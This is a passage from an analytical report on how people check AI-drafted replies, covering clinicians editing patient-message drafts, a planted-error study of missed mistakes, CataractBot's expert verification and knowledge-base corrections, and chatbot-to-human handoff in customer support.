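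| Groningen, 2024 (Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues) | 58% | 153 seconds with the draft, 157 without | 54 words with the draft, 34 without |

Clinicians in Groningen used less of the drafts' text than the high rate of use suggests. In more than half the cases where they started from a draft, less than a tenth of its wording matched the reply they sent. They drew substantially on the draft in 227 of 919 replies (25%), which is much closer to the American figures. The 153-second figure applies to those 227 replies.

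Tai-Seale and colleagues randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors to receive draft replies either immediately (25) or three weeks later (27). Another 70 doctors from the same departments, who had not volunteered, were a further comparison group. The team analysed 10,679 replies. Reading time rose by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). This ran from opening the message to pressing a reply button, so it included any time spent on the draft. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but the interval ran from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise, so the drafts may not have saved any writing time.

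Before the first group had drafts, its median reading time was 26 seconds and its median writing time was 70 seconds, so a fifth more reading adds about six seconds and 6% less writing saves about four. The pattern was similar among the Dutch clinicians. Those who kept a good part of the draft took 53 seconds before they began to write and then wrote for 74 seconds, compared with 34 and 88 seconds for those who chose a blank page.

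Unused drafts also take time. At NYU Langone, using a draft saved a median of 24 seconds, but clinicians used only about one in five. If they spent more than six seconds looking at each unused draft, the saving would disappear. Drafts appeared even when clinicians did not intend to use one, and the researchers, quoted by TechTarget, estimated that reading a patient's message and reviewing its draft takes more than twice as long as reading the message alone. The 24 seconds may also partly reflect easier messages, because clinicians chose when to use a draft.

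Many clinicians still like the drafts. In the Stanford study, scores for task load and work exhaustion fell even though the drafts did not save time. Editing a polite draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, and one of the San Diego doctors said that the drafts' empathetic tone made sending a reply feel better. People also overestimate how much time they save. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals from October 2026, found that users of generative AI thought it saved them about 26 minutes of documentation a day, yet their documentation burden did not differ significantly from that of non-users.

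### What doctors change, and whether newer drafts need less editing

In two cases, the doctor kept the pleasantries in a draft reply but changed the medical advice. One San Diego patient wrote that their knee had improved but their elbow hurt. The draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept the sentence about the knee, wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first. In the other case, the draft offered to prescribe a higher dose of a weight-loss drug. The doctor kept the good wishes for the patient's holiday but questioned the dose and its side effects.

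*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked at 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, people seldom used the drafts, almost always edited them when they did, and did not consistently save time. But those pilots mostly used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. The record system's own drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from systems the hospital had built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39. Clinicians also expected the newer drafts to take much less effort to edit. The team did not measure editing time, and better drafts may still take as long to read.

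A stricter test compares the draft with what a clinician would have written. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), clinicians answered 300 real messages, and software matched their replies with AI drafts sentence by sentence. A draft sentence with no match counted as a deletion, and a clinician's sentence with no match counted as an addition. On average, 93% of the text from three small models had to be deleted, and the drafts included 26% of what the clinicians had written. Training the models on 144,000 past conversations raised the share of text worth keeping from 7% to 15%, but reduced the share of the clinicians' content they included from 26% to 16%.

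This measure overstates how much doctors would edit, because a doctor may be happy to send a sentence they would not have written. The models were also small enough for a hospital to run itself. A more useful finding is that the models had particular trouble asking patients questions, such as where a pain is or whether they are taking their tablets. A draft that answers before asking such questions can look finished to the person checking it.

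An AI system's approval rate should be compared with the rate for human clinicians before anyone calls it low, because people's drafts also need edits. In simulated consultations for *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), supervising doctors reviewed messages to patients from an AI system and from human clinicians. They saw no clinically significant reason to edit the message in 55% of cases when the AI wrote it, 58.3% when another doctor did, and 45% when a nurse practitioner or physician assistant did.

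### Who gains from a suggested reply

The gains have been clearer in customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents while a company gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies during text chats. The agents could use, change or ignore each suggestion. Those with access to the tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

The tool's effect differed greatly between agents. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

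A likely reason is that the tool had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents. Its suggestions give beginners advice they would not have thought of, but top agents have to read suggestions that resemble their own usual replies. This would also explain the hospital results, since doctors already know how to answer most messages. It is also consistent with one of the hospital pilots in Hu and colleagues' review, in which nurses were more likely than doctors to recommend the drafts.

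This pattern makes checking difficult, because the people who gain most from a draft are often the least able to tell that it is wrong. Caddy deals with this by having a supervisor check the drafts that benefit the trainee. But the supervisor, like the top agent, gains little from the draft and still has to read it carefully.

### An experiment with planted errors

Approval rates and editing times don't show whether checkers notice mistakes. To find out, researchers have to know in advance which drafts are wrong. Biro and colleagues (2025) did this with 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area. Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, explain that each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI drafts and edited the drafts as they thought necessary. Four drafts contained an error:

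- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that understated the urgency of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the errors on average. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Only five flagged what the draft about a child with diabetic ketoacidosis had left out.

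Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth edited each faulty draft but left the error in place. A service that counts edited drafts as properly checked would be wrong about those replies.

The doctors were not suspicious of the tool. Afterwards, 95% called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% thought them safe to use.

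If ten of every 100 Caddy drafts were wrong and supervisors noticed one error in three, six or seven of the 80 approved answers would be wrong, or about one in 12. With the costs used earlier to choose a threshold, a check at this detection rate is worthwhile only for a narrow range of drafts.

The study had twenty doctors and four errors, too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. The doctors may also have been less careful because the simulation put no real patients at risk. In practice, doctors know their own patients, which might help them catch errors. However, 22% of the drafts had errors, and it is probably easier to stay alert when errors are that frequent than when a good system makes them rarely. The study also had no group that answered the same messages without drafts, so it is unknown how many doctors would have missed the child's condition anyway.

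### Automation bias and missing information

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automatic system's suggestions. Automation complacency is the related tendency to monitor a system less closely as it becomes more reliable. Biro and Ratwani offer both as explanations for the missed errors, along with two more general biases. People interpret a text in a way that confirms what they already believe, and once they have seen one plausible solution, they find it harder to think of another.

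The ketoacidosis case shows how these could work together. A parent describes a child who is being sick. The draft gives the common explanation, a stomach bug, in fluent, kindly prose. The doctor has just read several sound drafts and has many more messages waiting. The doctor can see in a few seconds that the draft makes sense. Working out what else the symptoms might mean takes longer, and nothing on the screen prompts the doctor to do so.

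Drafts can also influence the replies of doctors who do edit them. Hu and colleagues' review includes an oncology simulation in which six specialists answered patient messages with and without AI drafts. The edited replies were closer to the drafts than to the replies the doctors wrote unaided. The unaided replies more often told the patient to take some direct action. The doctors judged that about 7% of the drafts could have led to severe harm or death if sent unedited.

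False statements and omissions call for different kinds of checking. A checker can catch a false statement by comparing it with a source or with what they know. But a reply about stomach viruses may be dangerous because of what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true. To notice an omission, the checker has to form their own idea of a complete answer and compare the draft with that, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

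Omissions may also be the more common fault. Biro and Ratwani describe a second simulation, in which AI tools took notes on 11 scripted consultations. Doctors and researchers found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 notes, and missing content was the most frequent type. But the planted-error experiment doesn't prove that omissions are much harder to notice. Fifteen doctors missed the ketoacidosis, but at least 13 missed the misspelt drug name, which was in plain view.

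### Ways to make checking more reliable

The easiest remedy for document services to adopt is showing sources beside each claim. Caddy already links to its sources. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* describes a three-month trial of a similar assistant at Britain's Department for Education, where experts answer policy questions from regional officers. The assistant pointed to specific sections of the guidance. It couldn't handle questions that depended on local circumstances, but it helped experts who knew those circumstances find the relevant national rules.

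The experts in that trial made the decision themselves and used the AI as a researcher, which gave them a reason to open the source, whereas a supervisor with an approval button can approve a draft without opening it. Neither dxw nor the Caddy team has published detection rates with and without links, so the case for links relies on reasoning about how people check drafts. Links make it quicker to check a statement against its source, but they do little to reveal an omission unless the checker reads on and finds the missing condition.

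Highlighting could direct attention to the riskiest words. Biro and Ratwani suggest marking critical details such as drug names, which might have exposed the misspelling. The best evidence comes from programming, where Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers AI-written code with some parts highlighted. The programmers worked faster and made better-targeted edits when the highlights marked the parts that people were most likely to edit. Highlighting the parts to which the model had assigned the lowest probability brought no benefit over code without highlights.

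A document service could use its own records to learn which parts of a draft people edit. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) assembled 146,681 sets of patient message, AI draft and final reply from three months at Stanford to study errors automatically. But if checkers leave two-thirds of errors uncorrected, software trained on their edits will overlook the same mistakes. Highlighting may also encourage people to skim everything else, and it can't mark omissions. A separate warning, such as "the draft doesn't mention diabetes", would suit omissions better.

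Research on visual search supports planting test errors in drafts. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Errors are similarly rare for checkers at a service whose AI is nearly always right, and planting known errors makes them less rare. It also gives checkers feedback on mistakes they let through, which they otherwise seldom get.

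Nobody has shown that planting errors raises detection when people check AI drafts, but the visual task is similar enough to justify a trial. The software must stop each planted draft before it reaches an adviser or a client, and show the operator what they missed. Test questions should not hold up real ones. If one draft in 20 is a test, checking takes about 5% more time. Managers should be slow to judge individuals by the results, because an operator who catches ten of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

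Having the operator answer before seeing the draft has the most direct experimental support. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people made decisions about food with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide first and could then revise their answer. Others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's suggestion did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

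Doctors who wrote a full answer before seeing the draft would lose the time it saves, so this makes sense only for dangerous questions. A quicker option is to record only one decision before the draft appears, which could be how soon the patient needs to be seen. A doctor who has already chosen "today" is more likely to notice that the draft recommends rest and fluids. This would address the two most dangerous errors in the planted-error experiment, which both concerned urgency, but nobody has tested it on them.

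Giving each person fewer drafts would reduce fatigue and the time spent on useless ones. Clinicians at NYU ignored four drafts in five, and the researchers there recommend generating drafts only for messages likely to benefit. This could help or hurt error detection. If the software withholds its weakest drafts, the rest will be more reliable, and people become more complacent when a system is more reliable. The planted-error experiment involved only 18 messages, so a short queue alone doesn't make people careful.

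## Checking answers after they are sent, and correcting the knowledge base

Caddy sends advisers nothing until a supervisor has read the draft, whereas CataractBot shows patients the draft before their doctor has checked it. Microsoft Research built CataractBot with Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes the service's design and first trial.

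### From question to green tick

As in the hair-washing example, the system sends a draft answer with a question mark, the surgeon replies yes or no, and a verified answer gets a green tick. GPT-4 writes the draft from the three most relevant passages in the hospital's documents. Patients and their attendants (usually relatives) can type or speak in one of five languages.

The surgeon sees the draft answer, basic details about the patient, and the names of the documents the answer is based on. Patient coordinators check logistical answers in the same way, and either kind of expert can pass a question to the other. When an expert types a correction, GPT-4 merges the correction with its first answer and sends the result to the patient.

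The expert never sees this merged text, because a second check would take more time. Some experts in the trial weren't sure the software had understood them. In a later study, *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment...*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) checked 60 randomly chosen corrections and found that GPT-4 had merged them all properly. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. In *Editing with AI*, by Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), doctors from the same hospital group gave GPT-4o 134 editing instructions and could see and repair the results. GPT-4o got at least five instructions wrong, including one to remove the third sentence of an answer, where it deleted the second.

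If the surgeon hasn't responded within three hours, the question also goes to a second, more senior doctor, and either can answer. After six hours both get a reminder, and three times a day both get a list of everything overdue. The second doctor may never have met the patient and so tends to give more general answers.

### Why the hospital chose speed

Sankara sees more than 500 patients a day. Each doctor consults with about 50 patients and performs about ten cataract operations a day, and can't answer messages for hours while operating. Before CataractBot, patients repeatedly phoned the coordinators. Staff expected that patients who had to wait for a checked answer would keep phoning, or would search online and find advice meant for other hospitals. They were therefore comparing an unchecked draft based on the hospital's own documents with what patients might find elsewhere.

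That argument is sound if the drafts are better than the search results, but neither trial tested this. Some participants with urgent questions still used Google to double-check the unverified instant answer.

Ramjee and colleagues accept that checking answers before sending them may suit high-risk cases such as cancer treatment, where patients may value a verified answer more than a fast one. They propose an experiment to compare the two approaches. The question has become more pressing as the design spreads. The team released the software as BYOeB (Build Your Own expert Bot), an open-source platform that also runs ASHABot and OncoBot, a service for cancer patients. Microsoft's *HealthBots* also lists DRBot, for people with eye damage caused by diabetes.

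### What the two trials found

| | Pilot, November 2023 to January 2024 | 24-week deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and attendants | 49 | 318 |
| Messages | 343 | 1,992 |
| Experts | 4 doctors, 2 coordinators | 5 doctors, 2 coordinators |
| Average time to first answer | 11.8 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Average time to an expert's check | 163 minutes | 160 minutes |
| Medical answers approved | 69.8% | 84.5% |
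| Logistical answers approved | 58.6% | 69.5% |

The approval rates in the pilot column are based on all answers, while those in the deployment column are based only on answers that experts checked. In the deployment, experts left about a quarter of the logistical questions unresolved. If the unchecked answers are included, experts approved about 53% of logistical answers, slightly less than in the pilot. The medical rate hardly changes because experts dealt with nearly all of the medical questions.

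Experts marked 65.6% of answers accurate and complete during the first four weeks of the deployment and 84.6% during the last four. The team found hallucinations in only five queries. In one, a patient typed just "Reports?" and the bot falsely reassured them that the surgical team already had the test reports.

Not everyone wanted the service. Of the 550 people whom coordinators signed up for the deployment, 232 never sent a message.

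### When the bot doesn't know

In the deployment, the bot answered "I don't know" to 9.3% of medical questions and 23.3% of logistical ones. The causes call for different remedies:

- Gaps in the knowledge base caused 37.5% of these replies. One patient asked for examples of light yoga postures, and no document listed any. A doctor can fill such a gap once for everyone.
- Questions about one patient caused 29.4%, such as what sugar level that person should maintain before surgery. The team had deliberately kept the bot away from medical records and the hospital's schedule, for fear that the model might leak personal details.
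- Unclear or incomplete questions caused 22.4%. Experts often replied by asking for more information, such as the patient's hospital number. But the bot couldn't follow a conversation over several turns, so when the patient sent the number, it said "I don't know" again.

Speech and translation errors added to the problem. The bot couldn't answer 26.7% of spoken questions and 18.6% of those in Indian languages. The hospital had added voice and local languages for people who read little or no English, and these people were getting fewer answers.

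The bot also suggested questions it couldn't answer. GPT-4 wrote three related questions after each reply without consulting the knowledge base, partly to expose gaps in it. On the day before surgery, a typical attendant asked when to arrive, got "I don't know" and started tapping the suggested questions, and one attendant tapped nine of them.

Abstaining was correct in many of these cases, but users wanted a more helpful reply. One attendant asked whether the patient would have general or local anaesthesia, and would have liked to hear that nearly all cataract operations at the hospital use local. That reply would help most people, but it could mislead the few whose operations don't use local anaesthesia, unless it also included advice to confirm with their surgeon.

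### The hours before anyone checks

One patient in the pilot needed eye drops every two hours. The attendant complained that if a reply about the drops took longer than that, "the purpose is defeated". An expert's check took 163 minutes on average, or 191 if the expert corrected the answer. Someone who asks at a random moment between two doses has about an hour on average before the next one. If the check hasn't arrived by then, the patient must act on an unchecked answer, delay the drops or ask somebody else. Escalation doesn't help because it starts after three hours, when the dose is already overdue.

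Waiting times varied widely. Experts replied most often between 4 and 5 p.m., after most operations had finished, and next most often at lunchtime. In the larger deployment, the system escalated 52% of medical questions and 69% of logistical ones.

The harm that answers can do in those hours depends on what is wrong with them. In the pilot, about 77% of corrections added missing information and 11% fixed a factual error, so experts corrected factual errors in roughly 3% of all answers. Some of these errors cause needless worry rather than risky behaviour. The bot told one attendant that coughing on the day of surgery was dangerous because it raises pressure in the eye, and the doctor later said it was completely fine.

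The question mark offers some protection. One attendant began to trust the answers only after seeing the green tick. Four participants said they trusted the bot's unverified answers less after a doctor had corrected it. This caution makes patients safer, but those who always wait for the tick don't benefit from the instant reply.

A service could reduce the risk if it sorted questions by how soon the user will act on the answer. A question about drops due within the hour should go immediately to whichever doctor is free, and the service could withhold the dosage until that doctor has checked it.

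### How a correction becomes a stored answer

Every evening at eight, CataractBot emailed a spreadsheet of question-and-answer pairs to a senior cataract surgeon, whom the team called the knowledge base expert. For each pair, the surgeon decided whether the answer would apply to other patients and edited it if necessary. The surgeon left out "When to reach the hospital for my surgery?", for example, because the answer differs for each patient. At three in the morning, the software added the approved pairs to a document called the expert FAQ. The team instructed GPT-4 to prioritize this document over the rest of the knowledge base.

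In the pilot, the surgeon approved 72 of 91 corrected answers. In the deployment, the knowledge base expert approved 205 of 290, about half of them with changes. Most changes added information, and stored answers were on average 84% longer than what the first expert had typed. Other changes replaced specific dates or staff names with general wording.

Giving expert corrections priority over the documents makes sense because experts usually correct an answer when the documents are wrong or incomplete. But the priority never expires, so if the hospital later revises its guidelines, an old correction still outranks the new page.

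Newer versions of the service automate part of this work. In *DILBot*, according to Jain, software removes personal details, checks whether an answer is general, and generates paraphrases of the question. When a new question arrives, the software retrieves the 20 most similar stored questions, ranks them, and checks whether a stored answer fits the new question and is complete. The patient who asked about shampoo in the opening example got a stored answer this way. When the bot asks whether such an answer helps, patients can tell whether it is on the right subject, but not whether it is safe after an operation that had complications.

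### How the correction loop failed

In the pilot, the knowledge base expert approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and the bot gave it to three people before anyone fixed it. Surgical training doesn't help anyone spot an extra digit, but software could have compared the number with the hospital's directory. Storing an answer requires more care than approving a draft for one patient, because a wrong stored answer can reach everyone who asks the same question.

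Conflicting advice was harder to fix. The bot told a patient to wait ten days before washing their hair, and one surgeon approved the answer. Another surgeon corrected it to two weeks, and the knowledge base expert stored that correction too. From then on the bot answered "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days", and doctors kept changing its answers to match their own preferences. The knowledge base expert also sometimes overrode a colleague. When an operating doctor told one patient to wait a month before using a sewing machine, the expert stored the advice as about three weeks. Storing more corrections does not end the need for them when doctors disagree like this.

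Experts also neglected questions about individual patients. They left 25% of logistical questions unresolved, compared with 1.3% of medical ones. Many of the logistical questions came in the rush on the day before surgery, often from people repeating earlier questions. Sachdeva and colleagues also blame a lack of incentive. A coordinator who looks up one patient's surgery time can't add it to the knowledge base, so answering doesn't reduce future work. In about 18 cases, an expert marked an answer as wrong but never supplied a correction, which left the patient waiting for one.

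### Whether a rising approval rate means rising accuracy

The rise from 65.6% to 84.6% is the best evidence that the correction loop works, but several things could have contributed to it. "I don't know" replies fell by about eight percentage points over the same period. Experts usually mark these replies as inaccurate or incomplete, so the drop could account for up to eight of the 19 points. Answering more questions is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the bot's other answers became more accurate.

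Part of the remaining rise may come from the experts. One doctor in the pilot thought the answers had improved and added, "I am mostly just saying yes." The doctor may have been approving more answers because the bot was better or because they were checking less carefully. Sharma and colleagues found signs of automation bias when nine eye surgeons worked on 144 common questions from patients. When the surgeons could edit AI drafts directly, they changed only 34 of 144. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". In CataractBot's records, another surgeon corrected a similar answer. Whether a draft counts as accurate can therefore depend on who reviews it.

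Approval also becomes partly circular once the bot repeats what the doctors told it, because they are likely to agree with their own earlier corrections, right or wrong. If experts skip the questions the bot handles worst, the approval rate among checked answers also goes up.

In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, however, other surgeons who did not know how the answers had been produced rated AI drafts that doctors had reviewed as more accurate than answers that doctors had written from scratch. They rated 14 of the 144 unaided answers as harmful, compared with seven of the drafts edited directly and five of those edited through instructions. Patients may therefore be no worse off when a doctor approves an AI draft leniently than when the doctor writes a hurried reply.

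By July 2025, Jain reported more than 90% yes responses across three hospitals, but the same doubts apply to this figure. A hospital could test whether the answers had improved or approval had just become easier to get. It could give the same questions to an early and a late version of the bot, and have doctors grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them.

### Resolving conflicts between stored answers

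CataractBot's knowledge base expert had no overview of what was already stored on a subject, but software can provide one. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (2025) gives an example from checking Chinese names. A stored rule requires an exact match in spelling, and an expert later says that small variations are acceptable if other details, such as the date of birth, match closely. The software searches for stored rules on the same subject, a language model compares them with the new one, and the software marks the old rule as superseded, adding the date and a link to its replacement.

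Replacing an old answer with the newest one works when the advice has changed. But if two surgeons disagree about hair washing, each will keep replacing the other's answer. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each surgeon a separate part of the knowledge base, or storing a standard answer with a blank for the number of days. The bot would then tell patients what their own surgeon recommends. One surgeon in the editing study expected the hospital to want a single guideline for all its doctors instead. The hospital has to choose between these approaches before the software can enforce either.

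### Keeping, updating and deleting without approval

Some newer systems store answers without asking anyone. Liu, He and Zhang (2026), in *Help Without Being Asked*, describe Vigil, an assistant that ByteDance uses in customer support for its cloud platform. Vigil stays in the chat after a human analyst has joined and answers questions the analyst hasn't got to yet. If it can't answer, it takes the analyst's solution from the conversation and stores it. Otherwise, a language model reads the rest of the conversation and decides what to do with the stored material behind Vigil's answer:

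- It keeps the material if the analyst later says the same thing, or if nobody mentions the subject again.
- It updates the material if the analyst's answer differs slightly, adding the circumstances in which each answer applies.
- It deletes the material if the answer proves completely wrong and the material doesn't suit the question.

An upload error shows why stored answers need updating. Vigil learned from one conversation that encoding the file name differently fixed the error, and it suggested this to a second customer with the same error message. That customer's problem came from a bug in one version of the software, so Vigil added that condition to its stored answer.

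From March 2025 to January 2026, Vigil collected 272,325 entries, or about 880 a day. CataractBot's knowledge base expert reviewed fewer than two a day, which is little work for a senior surgeon, but nobody could review 880. On a sample of 300 support cases, an AI judge rated 59% of Vigil's answers correct. The figure was 41% without the review step and 15% for a language model alone, without any learned material. That 15% baseline doesn't show how Vigil compares with a knowledge base that people maintain. An error rate of about 40% may be tolerable while an analyst is in the chat, but not when a patient is deciding alone about eye drops.

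Treating silence as agreement is the weakest part of the design, because a customer who gives up looks the same as one who is satisfied. The team left out a button for negative feedback because people's reasons for giving it were too inconsistent to interpret.

In *GRACE* (Yi, Minot and Lee, 2026), a reviewer still checks claims. When the reviewer confirms one, the software treats it as trusted evidence and accepts other claims that follow from it. This saves experts' time, but an approved mistake would spread to the claims that depend on it. In a test on research papers, three rounds of this process raised accuracy from 22% to 49%, with a language model standing in for the expert. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all confirmed sources as equally reliable, although real sources go out of date.

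### Expiry dates and owners

In June 2025, a machine failure disrupted service for several ByteDance customers. An engineer described a temporary workaround while colleagues prepared a permanent fix, due within a day. Vigil stored the workaround and offered it to another customer hours later, before an analyst stepped in. The advice could have been obsolete by the next day, but Vigil deletes an entry only after it has led to a wrong answer. Setting an expiry date when an entry is stored would avoid this. The workaround might expire after a day and the advice on hair washing after a year. Since most expired answers will still be right, the service should have someone review them instead of deleting them.

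Changes to the documents should also trigger a review. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. Its software computes a digital fingerprint of each source file and rebuilds the search index when a fingerprint changes. Like GOV.UK Chat's automatic updates, this can't detect errors in unchanged files. If CataractBot linked each stored correction to the passage it corrected, the same check could flag corrections that a new guideline might have made outdated.

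Someone then has to do the reviewing. The assistant in *SiriusHelper* (2026) labels each support request with the relevant system and module, which helps identify the responsible team. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), software compares the answer supported by the documentation with how a person finally solved the problem, and uses the difference to propose repairs. A human reviewer makes the final decision. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), customer support staff report missing knowledge as they work, and both people and a language model check those reports.

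*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a process that could also help with the questions CataractBot's experts neglected. Software checks operators' replies against the knowledge base and separates missing general rules from missing facts about individual customers. If no document contains the rule, an editor asks the responsible team and records its answer. Missing customer facts go to developers, who can connect the assistant to the right data. At Sankara, the question about yoga postures would go to a surgeon, and the repeated questions about surgery times would go to whoever could give the bot access to the schedule.

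## Taking over a live conversation

CataractBot's doctors can answer hours after a patient asks. In a live chat, an operator has to step in while the user is waiting, often after several bad replies. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. A customer had paid 653 for a product, received a refund of 598 and asked why. The AI apologised, checked the refund and replied that it had gone through and there was no issue. A few messages later the customer asked, "Where is my money?" A human worker then found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

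### What sets off a takeover

A confidence threshold might well have missed this failure, because the AI's reply was correct about the refund it had checked. A better sign was that the customer raised the missing money again after the AI had declared the matter settled. A service can watch for repeated questions from the user, repeated answers from the AI, requests for a person, and signs that the user is upset.

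Some requests need a person no matter how well the AI understands them. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, describe a refund case in which an AI proposes a credit above the company's policy limit, so a person has to approve or change it. A fixed rule can catch such a case as soon as the amount is known, before the AI promises anything.

Distress is harder to handle because the AI's manner can make it worse. *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2021) reports that humanlike chatbots can lower angry customers' satisfaction, opinion of the firm and intention to buy again by raising unrealistic expectations. Making the AI sound more human is therefore a poor substitute for bringing in a person.

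### Predicting the moment from the dialogue

Machine-human chatting handoff is the task of spotting when a person should take over from a chatbot. For *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) collected 7,500 Taobao conversations between customers and a chatbot, 3,500 about clothing and 4,000 about makeup. Experts flagged the messages where a person should take over. They flagged a message if the customer asked for a person, got an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotion, and sometimes if either side repeated itself. They flagged about 19% of all messages.

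The team's model read each message in context, scored its emotion and difficulty, and compared it with everything said before. In one conversation, a customer asked how to use a "buy one get one free" offer, and the chatbot replied with a long list of promotions. The model flagged that reply five messages before the customer asked, "Is any human here?"

The model scored an F1 of 67 on the clothing data and 69 on the makeup data. F1 combines the share of flags that were right with the share of marked messages that the model flagged. The best of nine existing models scored about 62 on each dataset. Removing the comparison with earlier messages lowered F1 by 3.5 and 5.5 points, while removing the emotion score lowered it by only 1.1 and 3.6. Repetition was therefore the more useful sign, and a service can detect much of it without judging anyone's mood.

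F1 treats a flag one message early as a plain error, although an operator who arrives slightly early does little harm. Liu and colleagues therefore added a more tolerant score. In its simplest form, each flag earns:

credit = exp(−Δ² / 2T²)

Here Δ is the distance in messages from the nearest correct point, and T sets the tolerance. A flag one message off scores 0.61 when T is 1 and 0.95 when T is 3. The full version can also penalise late flags more than early ones, or early flags more if operators are scarce.

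This score doesn't penalize a model for missing points where it should have raised a flag, because it averages over the flags the model does raise, and each flag needs only one correct point nearby. In the promotions chat, a model that waited for "Is any human here?" would get full marks, the same as one that flagged only the chatbot's unhelpful list. Also, 93% of the conversations in the data had at least one point where a person should have stepped in, so a model tuned on them could raise too many false alarms in a service where most chats go well.

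Later models included more factors. Liu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, trained one model to predict both handoff and customer satisfaction, so that each prediction could inform the other. *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff* (2022) added the user's state and the cost of labour.

Language models can now decide when to hand off a conversation. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes one that questions customers and routes them to the right help. More than 90% of its handoffs were warranted, and it made more than 90% of the handoffs it should have made. But automated ratings of the conversations matched human ratings only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, compared with 76–92% on objective criteria. A service that relies on software to detect distress should check the results against people's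 judgements.

Changing the underlying model can also change when a service hands a conversation to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that language models differ widely in how readily they pass a decision to a person, and that neither size nor architecture predicts the difference. Letting a model reason at length and telling it the costs of errors and human review brought its choices close to the best possible. The tests used simple two-way predictions with known costs, so models may find it harder to weigh an operator's queue and an upset customer.

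### What happened after takeovers at Alibaba

Wang and colleagues studied what happened after the handoff. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 service workers to supervise an AI that handled some standard requests, while 345 others worked without it. One program monitored chats for customer frustration, and another for requests that had moved beyond the AI's abilities. Either could hand the chat to the supervising worker, who could also step in unprompted.

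The team matched 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar ones that workers in the other group had handled alone:

| What set off the takeover | Share of AI chats | Length of chat | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Customer's frustration or doubts | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
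| Worker's own judgement | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points, weak evidence | Down 0.52 |
| No takeover | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

The study modelled the logarithm of chat length and reported its coefficients directly as percentages (19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and 64.6%). The table shows the correctly converted percentages.

When a request was too hard for the AI, a takeover took extra time but left customers as satisfied as if a person had served them throughout. Takeovers prompted by customer frustration went much worse and tended to come late in the chat. Workers who stepped in on their own judgement did so earlier and did less badly. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention matters most.

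That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison probably exaggerates the damage. Everyone in the frustration group became frustrated or doubtful, while many in the matched group stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have been unhappy with a person too. Random assignment gives firmer evidence about the AI's chats as a whole, where ratings fell by 0.41 and repeat contacts did not change significantly.

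The workers also seemed to try less hard with frustrated customers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 when the request was too hard for the AI, and offered slightly worse solutions. The team suggests that the workers saw these chats as lost causes. The differences are small, though, and a worker who takes over near the end of a chat may have less left to say.

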